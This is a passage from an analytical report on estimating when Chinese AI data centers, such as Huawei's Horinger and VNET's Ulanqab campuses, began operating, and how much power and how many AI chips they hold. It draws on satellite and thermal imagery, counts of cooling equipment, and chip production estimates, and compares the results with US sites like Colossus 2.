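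| August 18, 2026 | 5 (South Zone) | Complete structure; colored ghosts on some fans | Running |

Satellite imagery from March 5, 2026 shows vapor above Building 1 but none above Building 4. If the weather had been too warm or dry for vapor to condense, Building 1 should not have shown any either. The comparison makes the lack of vapor above Building 4 stronger evidence that the building was not running.

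Two buildings at Horinger allow a rough check on the three-month fit-out that Epoch AI assumed at Ulanqab, and three months looks plausible for both. Building 5 was almost structurally complete on May 12, 2026 and had turning fans by August 18, 98 days later. Building 1 was complete by February 24, 2025 and had turning fans by June 11, 107 days later, although either event could have happened before the image that recorded it.

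Building 4 took far longer. Its structure was complete by February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but the first sign of operation came in May 2026. An analyst who ignored the missing towers and added three months would have dated the start of operation about a year too early. Huawei also makes its own AI chips, so it may be able to fill a building sooner than VNET, which has to wait for a tenant to bring servers.

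Building 2 has no recorded sign of operation. An image from June 7, 2026 shows a complete structure with some construction equipment still around it. The local government announced that the building's completion filing had gone through around September 23, and Epoch AI added three months to estimate a start date of December 22, 2026. Counting from the June image would have given an estimate of early September.

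Spinning fans do not prove that the servers have arrived, because engineers often test the cooling before a hall opens, using electric heaters that imitate the heat of servers. For an hour or a day, the building could look the same from outside as it would in normal operation.

The evidence for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus is weaker. Epoch AI judged Buildings 1 to 3 to be running in September 2025 because power and cooling were apparently in place, which shows only that the buildings could run.

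In a December 2025 image of the same campus, some chillers on Buildings 4 and 5 appear to have snow in their fan openings. Epoch AI concludes that these chillers were idle and that the others were running. The second conclusion is weaker, since wind or sun might have cleared the other openings. A hall can also be running while some of its chillers are idle, because operators install spare units and a hall needs less chiller cooling in very cold weather.

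Epoch AI did not count Buildings 4 to 6 as running on the date of that image, but expected them to be ready by January 3, 2026. Its July 2026 entry lists no later sharp image, so half the campus's estimated capacity depends on that expectation.

### What heat measurements add

A thermal infrared image might show signs of operation when a photograph does not. The Federation expects that heat could be visible from the walls and roofs of data halls, the chillers and the substations.

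The main published example of a large computing site seen from orbit comes from SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images. SatVu (2025) released a 3.5 m resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and says that heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that the company's images can detect when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before a public announcement. Neither text compares the images with electricity records or other ground truth. Thick cloud also blocks thermal infrared, although SatVu advertises monitoring that works regardless of weather.

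SatVu published the Rockdale image more than three months before it launched HotSat-2 in March 2026. The new satellite's first published images show two oil refineries, in Cuba and India, and a natural gas plant in Australia. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), HotSat-2 recorded activity at the Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. This demonstration is more convincing than Rockdale because the announcement supported it. But refineries have furnaces and flares, which are much hotter than a data center's chillers.

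None of these examples is a Chinese data center. Epoch AI's entries for Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei mention no thermal images either.

Drone flights in the United States give a better idea of what thermal images could add. The best-documented case is the data center at Vineland, where the cloud company Nebius provides computing to Microsoft. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) used satellite images to track the first building. They took the chillers on its roof as evidence that Nebius had received the first 25 MW around October 2025, and estimated that the full 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026.

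SynMax flew a thermal drone over the same building on March 9, 2026, and found all the rooftop cooling in place but uniformly cold. SynMax reported that a second flight on June 3 also found no heat. The first clear sign of operation came on June 25, when parts of the rooftop cooling were warm and about 25 of the site's 62 generators were running, according to SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report*. By August, Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* listed the site as operational, with 50 MW of IT power.

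According to Cleanview, Nebius says it delivered the first two blocks of capacity on time, in November 2025 and February 2026. Residents also recorded a persistent hum in March, although engine tests or construction equipment could have caused it. Nebius and SynMax may both be right if Nebius means that it handed over space with power and cooling, while SynMax was looking for heat from working servers. Epoch AI warns that companies define "operational" differently, with some counting from the first use of power and others from the day their computers come online.

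Whatever Nebius meant, the building had all its cooling equipment by March 9 and was still cold 86 days later. An ordinary satellite photograph from April would have shown a finished data center, but not whether it was giving off heat. The Ulanqab dates could be wrong in the same way because they are based only on finished structures.

Outside observers can also date the start of operations too late. At a campus in Red Oak, Texas, SynMax found one unit running on January 21, 2026, while an industry database still listed it as under construction with a start date of February 28.

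SynMax offers these flights for $1,000 each. A foreign researcher is unlikely to get permission to fly a drone over a data center in Inner Mongolia, so the nearest substitute there is thermal satellite imagery, which is coarser.

### Company schedules and what the images show

Analysts also use satellite images to check the dates that companies announce. The Federation tried this with a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna planned as 20 halls of 5 MW each.

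Khazna first said on October 15, 2024 that work had started, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But the foundations were unfinished in an image from April 3, and work on them was continuing in images from late May and June. What looks like steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but considers the announcement optimistic or timed to make progress look better.

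Khazna also postponed the opening. In October 2024 it expected the data center to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the original date was doubtful even before satellite images could be used to check it.

SynMax has compared schedules with satellite images of data center projects across the United States. The company found that almost 40% of the projects due in 2026 were at risk of delay, according to an April 16, 2026 Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* puts those delays at more than three months.

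SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* explains that the company records when land is cleared and when the first structure appears, then uses the history of earlier projects to estimate when a new one will open. At one site, it saw clearing on September 3, 2025 and the first structures on March 3, 2026. The owner's target was June 30, 2026, but SynMax's median estimate was April 20, 2027. In another case, the model's estimate was more than seven months ahead of schedule. SynMax says it uses no permits or interviews, but Tom's Hardware describes a cross-check against both.

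The Shackelford campus in Texas, one of the main examples, had ten buildings due in the second half of 2026. But Tom's Hardware reports that images from early April showed six cleared plots and signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said the work was on schedule.

Epoch AI saw more progress than that. In its image from mid-April, three buildings had steel frames and one was getting a roof. Even so, it uses the completion date in a state filing to estimate that the first building will start operating in August 2027. The two groups counted the buildings under construction differently but agree that the original schedule was unrealistic.

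Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute a separate and larger claim, that half of the US capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. That claim came from Sightline Climate, which counted only about 5 GW under construction out of 12 GW due. SemiAnalysis found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. Much of the supposedly late capacity came from early announcements that no careful forecaster would have expected in 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the end of the year had moved by less than 5% in six months. The share of projects counted as late therefore depends heavily on which announcements an analyst treats as real schedules.

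Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe visible delays. At a campus in Denton, Texas, several buildings still had no chillers in late October 2025, so they concluded that the company Core Scientific would not deliver the 250 MW it had promised by the end of the year. Missing chillers are much better evidence that a building is idle than installed chillers are that it is running. An AI building that depends on outdoor chillers cannot run without them, but it can stand idle with all of them in place, as happened at Vineland.

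Analysts could apply SynMax's method to China, since free images often show both of the dates it needs. But they would need construction times from past Chinese projects, because estimates based on American ones would probably be too late. Even a Chinese average could mislead, since construction times at Ulanqab range from 15 months to a projected three years for buildings on the same campus with the same landlord.

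### Finished buildings with little to do

Chinese local governments compete for data centers, and some have more than they can fill. Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that some experts fear this competition will lead to overbuilding as towns and counties win projects that once went to major cities. The authorities in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, plan to spend 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion) on a computing park by 2030. According to the industry association's figures from 2025, three inland clusters were already using well under half of their racks.

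Ulanqab is doing better but also has many unused racks. According to local authorities' figures in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026), companies have built 720,000 racks in the city's high-tech zone and operate 460,000 of them, leaving 260,000, or 36%, out of use. The article promotes the city and appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, so the figures probably don't overstate how many racks are unused.

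Some of those racks may be waiting for servers. Electricity use by Ulanqab's computing industry grew by 90% in the year to the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua. If the number of racks grew at the same rate and each waited three months for fit-out, about 15% would be out of use at any time, even if every rack had a customer. For 36% to be out of use, the average wait would have to be more than eight months. Either fit-out there takes much longer than Epoch AI assumes or many racks have no customer, and satellite photographs cannot show which.

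To estimate the chips in Huawei's buildings at Horinger, Epoch AI applies the rack occupancy reported for the surrounding area, about 76%. That average may not fit a company that fills halls with its own chips. Occupancy is also weak evidence of how heavily the chips are used, because a company can rent a rack and leave its servers idle for much of the day.

Turning fans don't show that a hall is busy either, since they may turn just to remove the heat that servers give off when they have no work. Fan speed would be more informative, but the Federation notes that analysts cannot determine it from satellite images. Speed would also depend on the weather, since the same servers need less air on a cold day. UCloud, a cloud company in Ulanqab, uses chillers that draw on the cold outdoor air, and Xinhua reports that the climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months a year. A photograph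 also shows only one moment, always in daylight.

Electricity records would be a better measure of use, but the public figures cover whole cities or industries, so they cannot show which data halls are busy. In Ulanqab, revenue from computing grew by only 12% while electricity use grew by 90%. Falling prices could explain part of the gap, and so could companies that compute for themselves and book the income elsewhere.

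## Estimating electrical power from cooling equipment

Foreign researchers rarely have electricity figures for a Chinese data center, so they estimate its power from the cooling equipment outside the building. Epoch AI has used this method at Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei.

### Why cooling capacity tracks power

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a hall whose servers draw 100 MW has to remove 100 MW of heat. If the cooling system can remove only 80 MW, the hall will get hotter until the servers slow down or shut off. The owner therefore has to install enough cooling for the servers it plans to run, and has little reason to buy several times as much.

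The cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity needs to be somewhat higher than the IT power. According to Epoch AI, cooling capacity falls between the IT power and the total facility power. Its ratio to IT power is called the cooling overhead. At a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, for example, this ratio would be between 1 and 1.4.

### From fans to megawatts

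Epoch AI uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Suppose a hall has 60 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.2. The chillers can remove 120 MW in total, so the IT power is 100 MW.

An analyst can count the chillers in a sharp image but has to estimate the capacity of each one. Epoch AI does this with regression models, which are formulas fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs include the number and diameter of a unit's fans and the floor area the unit covers.

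These features are useful because they limit how much air a unit can move. An air-cooled chiller gives off heat in proportion to the mass of air that passes through it and how much that air warms. Warming one kilogram of air by 10 °C takes about 10 kilojoules, so a chiller that warms 100 kg of air per second by 10 °C gives off about 1 MW. If the fans on different chillers are similar, a chiller with twice as many fans can remove about twice as much heat. Epoch AI's model for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans.

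Cooling towers need a separate model because they remove much of their heat by evaporation. Water runs over a porous material called fill while a fan draws air through it. Barth, Menberg and colleagues explain in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* that capacity depends strongly on the air flow and the volume of fill. Fan diameter is a rough guide to the air flow, and floor area to the volume of fill.

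Small errors matter more in measuring a fan's diameter than in counting fans. In an image with 30 cm pixels, an analyst who places the edge of a 5.5 m fan one pixel too far in on each side will measure a diameter of 4.9 m and underestimate the fan's area by 21%.

### A check against a permit in Omaha

Epoch AI tested its tower model on a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these features, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

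A permit document lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry measures tower capacity in cooling tower tons and counts three gallons per minute as one ton, so the towers have a capacity of 48,160 tons. One ton is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts, so the total is 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

The permit figure depends on counting three gallons per minute as 15,000 British thermal units per hour, which assumes that the tower cools the water by 10 °F (about 5.6 °C). If the water cooled by only 8 °F, the same flow would carry 20% less heat. Barth and colleagues instead count three gallons per minute as 3.51 kW of cooling. By that measure, the Omaha towers would support only 169 MW. The two conventions differ mainly because the first includes heat from the chiller's compressor, which the tower must remove along with the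 heat from the servers.

The check is also weak evidence of the servers' power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that each building has 79 MW of IT power. Dividing 210.5 MW by 1.2, the highest overhead consistent with the peak PUE that Epoch AI assumes for Google, would give 175 MW, more than twice as much. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for denser racks. An analyst with only the image and the two formulas would have estimated the towers' capacity correctly but greatly overestimated the building's power, at least by Epoch AI's figure.

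### The cooling count at Horinger

At Huawei's Horinger campus, the buildings within each zone are nearly identical, but their cooling equipment differs. Cottier and Bye compare two pairs of buildings in an image from August 18, 2026. In the North Zone, one building had three cooling towers and several small air-cooled chillers on its roof, while its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. The two South Zone buildings had many more cooling towers and chillers.

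The equipment in both places had not changed for at least six months, so the North Zone's roofs were probably not still being fitted out. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North Zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

That left two buildings in the South Zone and two in the West Zone. The cooling model puts their combined IT power at 286 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, total facility power would be about 400 MW.

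The figures in Epoch AI's timeline of the campus are lower because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by the local rack occupancy of about 76%. The table shows the IT power that the timeline adds when each building opens, and the building's capacity before that reduction.

| Building | Zone | IT power in the timeline | IT power capacity before the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | 42 MW | 55 MW |
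| 2 | West | 46 MW | 61 MW |
| 4 | South | 45 MW | 59 MW |
| 5 | South | 83 MW | 109 MW |
| All four | | 216 MW | 284 MW |

The 284 MW differs from 286 MW because the published figures are rounded. When Epoch AI updated the timeline on November 6, 2026, it did not expect Building 2 to open until late December, so it counted only 170 MW as running.

Building 5 has almost twice the estimated power of Building 4, although they are in the same zone and look similar. An analyst who estimated power from floor area would have missed this difference and also counted the North Zone as if it were full of AI servers.

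The 400 MW estimate is less certain than the 286 MW estimate because it also assumes a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI bases this default partly on an Uptime Institute survey, which found an average PUE of 1.44 at data centers of 30 MW or more. It also cites 1.35, which SemiAnalysis uses for a typical rented AI data center. Huawei's buildings may have a lower PUE, since Horinger has a cold climate and cooling towers generally use less electricity than air-cooled equipment. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the four buildings would need 343 MW.

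### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI had reliable figures for cooling capacity in two cases, and its cooling model matched them almost exactly. At other sites, it compared the model with reference values for power, such as estimates based on the number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values.

This range may overstate the model's accuracy at new sites. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations, and a model adjusted to fit a set of sites will usually do better on those sites than on others. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a better guide to the model's accuracy at a new site.

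Errors could be even larger according to product specifications, which show that a cooling unit's true capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on the conditions under which it runs. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an earlier explanation from Epoch AI that attributes this range to the chosen fan speed. Two identical chillers can therefore have different capacities if their owners run the fans at different speeds. Epoch AI has not seen errors this large in practice.

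The effect on the Horinger estimate is considerable:

| Assumed error | IT power of the four buildings | Total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 286 MW | 400 MW |
| Same range as at the reference sites | 242 to 371 MW | 339 to 520 MW |
| Factor of 1.4 | 204 to 400 MW | 286 to 561 MW |
| Factor of 2 | 143 to 572 MW | 200 to 801 MW |

Adding up the estimates for the four buildings probably doesn't reduce the error much. Errors cancel when some estimates are too high and others too low, but Huawei may well have used the same type of cooling tower in all four buildings. If so, any error in the model's estimate for that type of tower will push all four estimates in the same direction.

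Every site Epoch AI names when explaining these checks is American, and its records for Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei do not list permits as evidence. The error ranges are therefore useful for China mainly if Chinese companies choose and run their cooling equipment much as American companies do.

Two analyses of cooling equipment at **Colossus 2**, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI began building in 2025, reached similar estimates. In *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers on August 22, 2025, and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives 121 chillers on September 8, which could also support 200 MW.

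SpaceX later described the site in an S-1, which a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The first group of computers had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and used about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 to include networking and other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. The chillers' 200 MW was 16% lower.

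By June 2026 the site was much larger, and Epoch AI made two estimates from its visible equipment. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the gas turbines nearby could supply about 900 MW. The company's figures imply about 946 MW, so the cooling estimate was 10% too low and the turbine estimate 5% too low. Both estimates were close, but Epoch AI had the filing when it made the comparison, so this was not a blind test.

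A rough estimate can be enough to refute an exaggerated claim. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling at the site. Even if the true cooling capacity had been twice that, it would have been 700 MW, still well short of 1 GW.

Barth and colleagues independently tested the same kind of model. They fitted their formulas to specifications for 527 air-cooled chillers and 959 cooling towers, then compared the results with the rated capacity of installed equipment. For 36 chillers at a research campus in Karlsruhe, Germany, the model's total was 16.0 MW, 7.7% above the true figure of 14.9 MW. The average deviation was 18.5%.

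Cooling tower capacity was much harder to estimate. The researchers used New York State's registry to check the model's estimates for 596 towers in Manhattan with a combined capacity of 2.3 GW. The model overestimated the total by 23%, and the average deviation was 48%. It generally overestimated the capacity of towers above 16 MW. This could matter for AI data centers, because the towers at Omaha average about 30 MW each.

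Most of the error came from converting size to capacity, so sharper satellite images would not solve the problem. The researchers' software already measured the total floor area of cooling towers and counted the total number of chiller fans to within 1%. Epoch AI's tower model may be more accurate than theirs because it can use fan diameter as well as floor area, but confirming this would require testing both models on the same towers.

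Barth and colleagues then corrected their model with the known capacities. The uncertainty still averaged 51% for a single building in Manhattan, compared with about 2% for the whole borough, where thousands of errors could cancel out. A researcher studying one Chinese campus faces a problem closer to the single-building case.

### Misidentified and hidden cooling

The largest known error in Epoch AI's method came from mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Its researchers applied the cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were condensers, which have large fans like cooling towers but do not evaporate water. A condenser fan removes much less heat than a cooling tower fan of the same size.

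The researchers noticed this mistake because the estimate was absurdly high. They might have accepted one that was only 50% too high. Barth and colleagues point out that some technical literature also uses "cooling tower" for air-cooled condensers, which adds to the confusion.

The same uncertainty affects at least one Chinese estimate. Epoch AI's record for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus describes the new equipment as chillers but lists the type of cooling as unknown. Epoch AI estimates 169 MW of IT power for the six buildings, or about 28 MW each. That estimate is less certain than one for a site with clearly recognizable cooling towers, unless Alibaba or someone who has visited the site identifies the equipment.

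Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI excludes these buildings from its model because the formulas need a number of units. Applying the model anyway would give an estimate of almost no power. The lack of visible equipment in part of Horinger's North Zone is stronger evidence than it would be at an unfamiliar site, because similar Huawei buildings on the campus have many cooling towers on their roofs.

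### Sources of error in China

Spare units lead to overestimates. Data center operators install extra cooling units so the servers keep running when one fails or needs maintenance. If a hall needs ten chillers and has twelve, an estimate based on all twelve will be 20% too high. Epoch AI's formula has no separate term for spares. Tuning the model to American sites may have corrected for the usual number of spares there, but Chinese companies may install more or fewer. The chillers with snow in their fan openings at Zhangbei may have been spares.

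Adding the capacities of equipment that runs at different times can cause a similar error. At Horinger, the roofs in the South Zone have both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. If Huawei runs both at full capacity on the hottest days, their capacities should be added. If it uses the chillers mainly in winter, when water in a tower could freeze, adding them would count the same servers twice.

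At Colossus 1, an older xAI data center in Memphis, workers were removing some air-cooled chillers and adding large cooling towers in September 2025, and by February 2026 they had disconnected or removed all the chillers (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026). An analyst with a single image from that autumn would have seen both kinds of equipment and might have added their capacities, even though the towers were replacing the chillers.

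When chillers are indoors, an analyst can still use this method by counting the cooling towers that carry their heat away. Towers with a fan at the bottom or side are a greater difficulty. Barth and colleagues found these harder to detect than towers with a fan on top, even in images of Manhattan with a resolution of 9 to 15 cm. In a 30 cm satellite image, such a tower could look like an ordinary metal box with a grille.

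Cooling units can remove more heat in cold climates. A dry cooler, which passes warm water through coils and blows outside air over them, removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the water and the air. With water at 45 °C, air at 25 °C can carry away about twice as much heat as air at 35 °C. If the model uses higher summer temperatures than those at a site in Inner Mongolia, it will underestimate the site's power.

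Some data centers in the region also have no central chiller plant, which most American data centers keep for their air-cooled equipment and for flexibility. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab that belongs to the wind turbine maker Envision. Its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop. This design is common in Inner Mongolia, and operators in northern China have used it at scale for years.

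Such a site still has to release its heat outdoors, so it should have outdoor cooling units to count. But an analyst who expects chillers may misidentify those units, as happened at Fairwater. A model based mainly on chillers and cooling towers may also estimate their capacity incorrectly.

Spares and duplicate equipment make a power estimate too high, while cool air and hidden fans make it too low. Epoch AI estimates 221 MW for the four buildings it counts as running at VNET's Ulanqab campus, but nobody has published enough evidence to say which kind of error is larger there.

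### Substations and generators as second estimates

A substation's capacity can provide a separate estimate because it limits how much power a site can draw from the grid. The Federation of American Scientists used this method at Colossus 1, which has three substations. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image that labeled one as 8 MW and another, not yet built, as 150 MW. The third is about the same size as the second, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

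The utility's other statements broadly support this. In May 2025 it said that the site was receiving 8 MW from the first substation and 142 MW from the second, and that a new substation would provide another 150 MW. The inference was therefore sound, but it came after the utility's statement, because the image that the Federation used to compare the substations dates from October 2025. It also depended on knowing the capacity of a similar substation next door, a figure that foreign researchers seldom have for a Chinese site.

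The three substations can supply 300 MW in total, which has to cover cooling and losses as well as servers. At a peak PUE of 1.4, an estimate based on the substations alone would be only 214 MW of IT power, more than a third below Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW for Colossus 1. Anthropic, which rents the whole site, has said that it has more than 300 MW.

Gas turbines make up the difference. Cleanview counted 12 in satellite images and put the capacity of each at about 16.5 MW, which adds 198 MW to the 300 MW from the grid. Dividing the 498 MW total by 1.4 gives 356 MW of IT power, only 5% more than Epoch AI's estimate. According to the Federation, Epoch AI's power estimates for the site range from about 200 to 500 MW. Adding up the power supply gave a good estimate here only because the analysts had found every power source and knew its capacity.

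The date of the image matters too. The third substation at Colossus 1 looked complete on September 17, 2025, but did not appear to be connected to the building. Red cables connected the two by February 2026. An analyst who counted the substation as soon as it looked finished would have added 150 MW to the estimate too early.

Chinese substations are harder to use because many are indoors, which hides the transformers. Building size is a poor substitute because gas-insulated equipment takes up less room than open-air equipment. At Zhangbei, Epoch AI treated the large substation as a sign that the campus had power but did not use it to estimate how much.

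The capacity of a site's backup generators depends on how much of the site the owner wants to protect. Owners often install enough to support the whole data center at peak power, in which case 40 generators of 2.5 MW each would suggest a facility of about 100 MW. But some of the largest AI data centers have backup for much less than their peak power, so a generator count may give only a lower limit.

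The capacity of each generator is also hard to judge in satellite images. If no air-quality permit is available, the analyst has to guess a generator's capacity from the size of its enclosure.

An analyst with enough evidence can weigh such estimates against each other. For the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six sources, including company reports and estimates from cooling equipment and chips, and settled on 147 MW of total power per building.

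For China, the most useful next step may be to test the cooling model on a campus whose power capacity is already public. Galaxy is a good candidate because Tan and colleagues report that its first phase has a capacity of 120 MW and opened in August 2026, and their visit provides some information about the type of cooling. An analyst could count the outdoor units in one 30 cm image and compare the model's estimate with the 120 MW. A single campus could not show how accurate the model is across the country, but it would test the model on a cooling design common in Inner Mongolia.

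## Estimating AI chips and computing capacity from power

To calculate how many AI chips a building could run, analysts need its estimated IT power and the type of chip. Satellite images don't show the chip type, so analysts infer it from sales estimates, company statements and the date the building opened.

### From megawatts to chips

When Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site has, it uses this formula:

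Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power of one AI chip. The server overhead accounts for the rest of the server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead accounts for networking and other equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chips. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates the server overhead from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads, which it takes from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack.

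Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak 8-bit performance to get the site's computing capacity, then converts the result to H100e.

VNET's campus at Ulanqab is a simple example because Epoch AI assumes that every chip there is a Huawei Ascend 910C. Epoch AI's published totals imply that each chip uses about 900 W. Multiplying that by the factor of 1.74 gives about 1.57 kW of IT power per chip, so the campus's 221 MW would support about 141,000 chips. A 910C performs at about 0.76 H100e, according to Huawei's disclosures, so these chips would provide about 107,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figure is 108,000, and the difference comes from rounding.

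A factor based on an Nvidia rack may not suit Huawei's systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks, while the Nvidia rack holds 72 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data center could power 520 CloudMatrix systems, or about 200,000 chips, with about 360 MW going to computing hardware. That is 1.8 kW per chip. Using this figure, Epoch AI would count about 13% fewer Huawei chips. The figure is higher than Epoch AI's partly because ChinaTalk sets aside 48 MW for ordinary processors and storage.

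### Inferring the type of chip

Epoch AI estimates which chips each company owned at a given time and assumes that chips enter service about three months after they are sold. For a Google data center running in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips. Epoch AI bases some of its ownership estimates on its data center research, which could make the reasoning circular. It says it uses only the ownership figures that don't depend on that research.

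For Huawei, analysts can compare a building's opening date with estimates of chip production. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them the older 910B. They expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. A Huawei building that opened at the end of 2025 is therefore much more likely to hold 910C chips than one that opened a year earlier.

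Production forecasts are less useful for predicting what future buildings will hold. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 without smuggled parts, because it was running out of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in most leading AI chips. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and that half will be a new model, the 950PR. This model probably uses slower memory, so an analyst relying on the 2025 forecast would not have expected it.

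### Huawei's chips at Horinger

The type of chip is easier to infer at Horinger because Huawei owns the campus and makes its own chips. Huawei documents also indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which are designed mainly for training and running large AI models.

Cottier and Bye assumed a four-month lag between a chip's sale and its installation. Building 1 was running by June 2025, so they assumed it holds chips sold by about February, mostly 910Cs with some 910Bs. They assumed the three later buildings hold only 910Cs.

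After the reduction to 76% rack occupancy, the three running buildings have 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's timeline gives these figures for each building:

| Building | Running from | Chips assumed | IT power at 76% occupancy | Computing capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | Mostly 910C, some 910B | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | May 2026 | 910C | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | August 2026 | 910C | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
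| Running total | | | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| 2 | Late December 2026 (expected) | 910C | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |
| All four | | | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |

The running total corresponds to about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips. Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

They also checked whether Huawei had made enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used about 11% of the available stock by August, which is plausible for one of the company's largest sites.

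The estimate of 81,000 H100e assumes 76% occupancy. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three running buildings, it would be about 107,000. This adjustment complicates comparisons with other Chinese sites. Cottier and Bye searched the major hubs and found only two campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one of which is VNET's at Ulanqab. But Epoch AI's record for Ulanqab mentions no reduction for empty racks. At 76% occupancy, Ulanqab would have about 82,000 H100e, about the same as Horinger.

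Building 5 may also contain newer chips than Cottier and Bye assumed. It was running by August 2026, so its chips would have been on sale by April, assuming a four-month lag. Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter. Newer chips would lower the estimate. Building 6 should open in early 2028 with the related Ascend 950DT, and Epoch AI expects it to add only 37,000 H100e for 135 MW. At that ratio, Building 5 would provide about 23,000 H100e instead of 40,000, and the campus total would fall to about 64,000.

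The new chips are not necessarily worse for AI work, because H100e measures only 8-bit performance. It doesn't account for the 950DT's memory, which is faster than the 910C's, or its 4-bit calculations, which run twice as fast as its 8-bit ones.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, probably the world's largest AI data center, has a computing capacity of 1,112,000 H100e, about 14 times Horinger's. Across the 90% interval for Horinger's capacity, that ratio ranges from about 8 to about 31.

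The table compares the two sites with Ulanqab and with Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei.

| Site | IT power | Chips assumed | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,175 |
| Ulanqab | 221 MW | Huawei 910C | 108,000 H100e | 489 |
| Horinger | 170 MW | Huawei 910C and 910B | 81,000 H100e | 476 |
| Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 H100e | 189 |

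Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger, and its chips provide about 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt. Multiplying these ratios gives the 14-fold gap in capacity. ChinaTalk's figures give a similar ratio per megawatt. A 400 MW site would run about 155,000 Nvidia chips or 200,000 Huawei chips, and the Nvidia chips would provide 2.6 times as many H100e.

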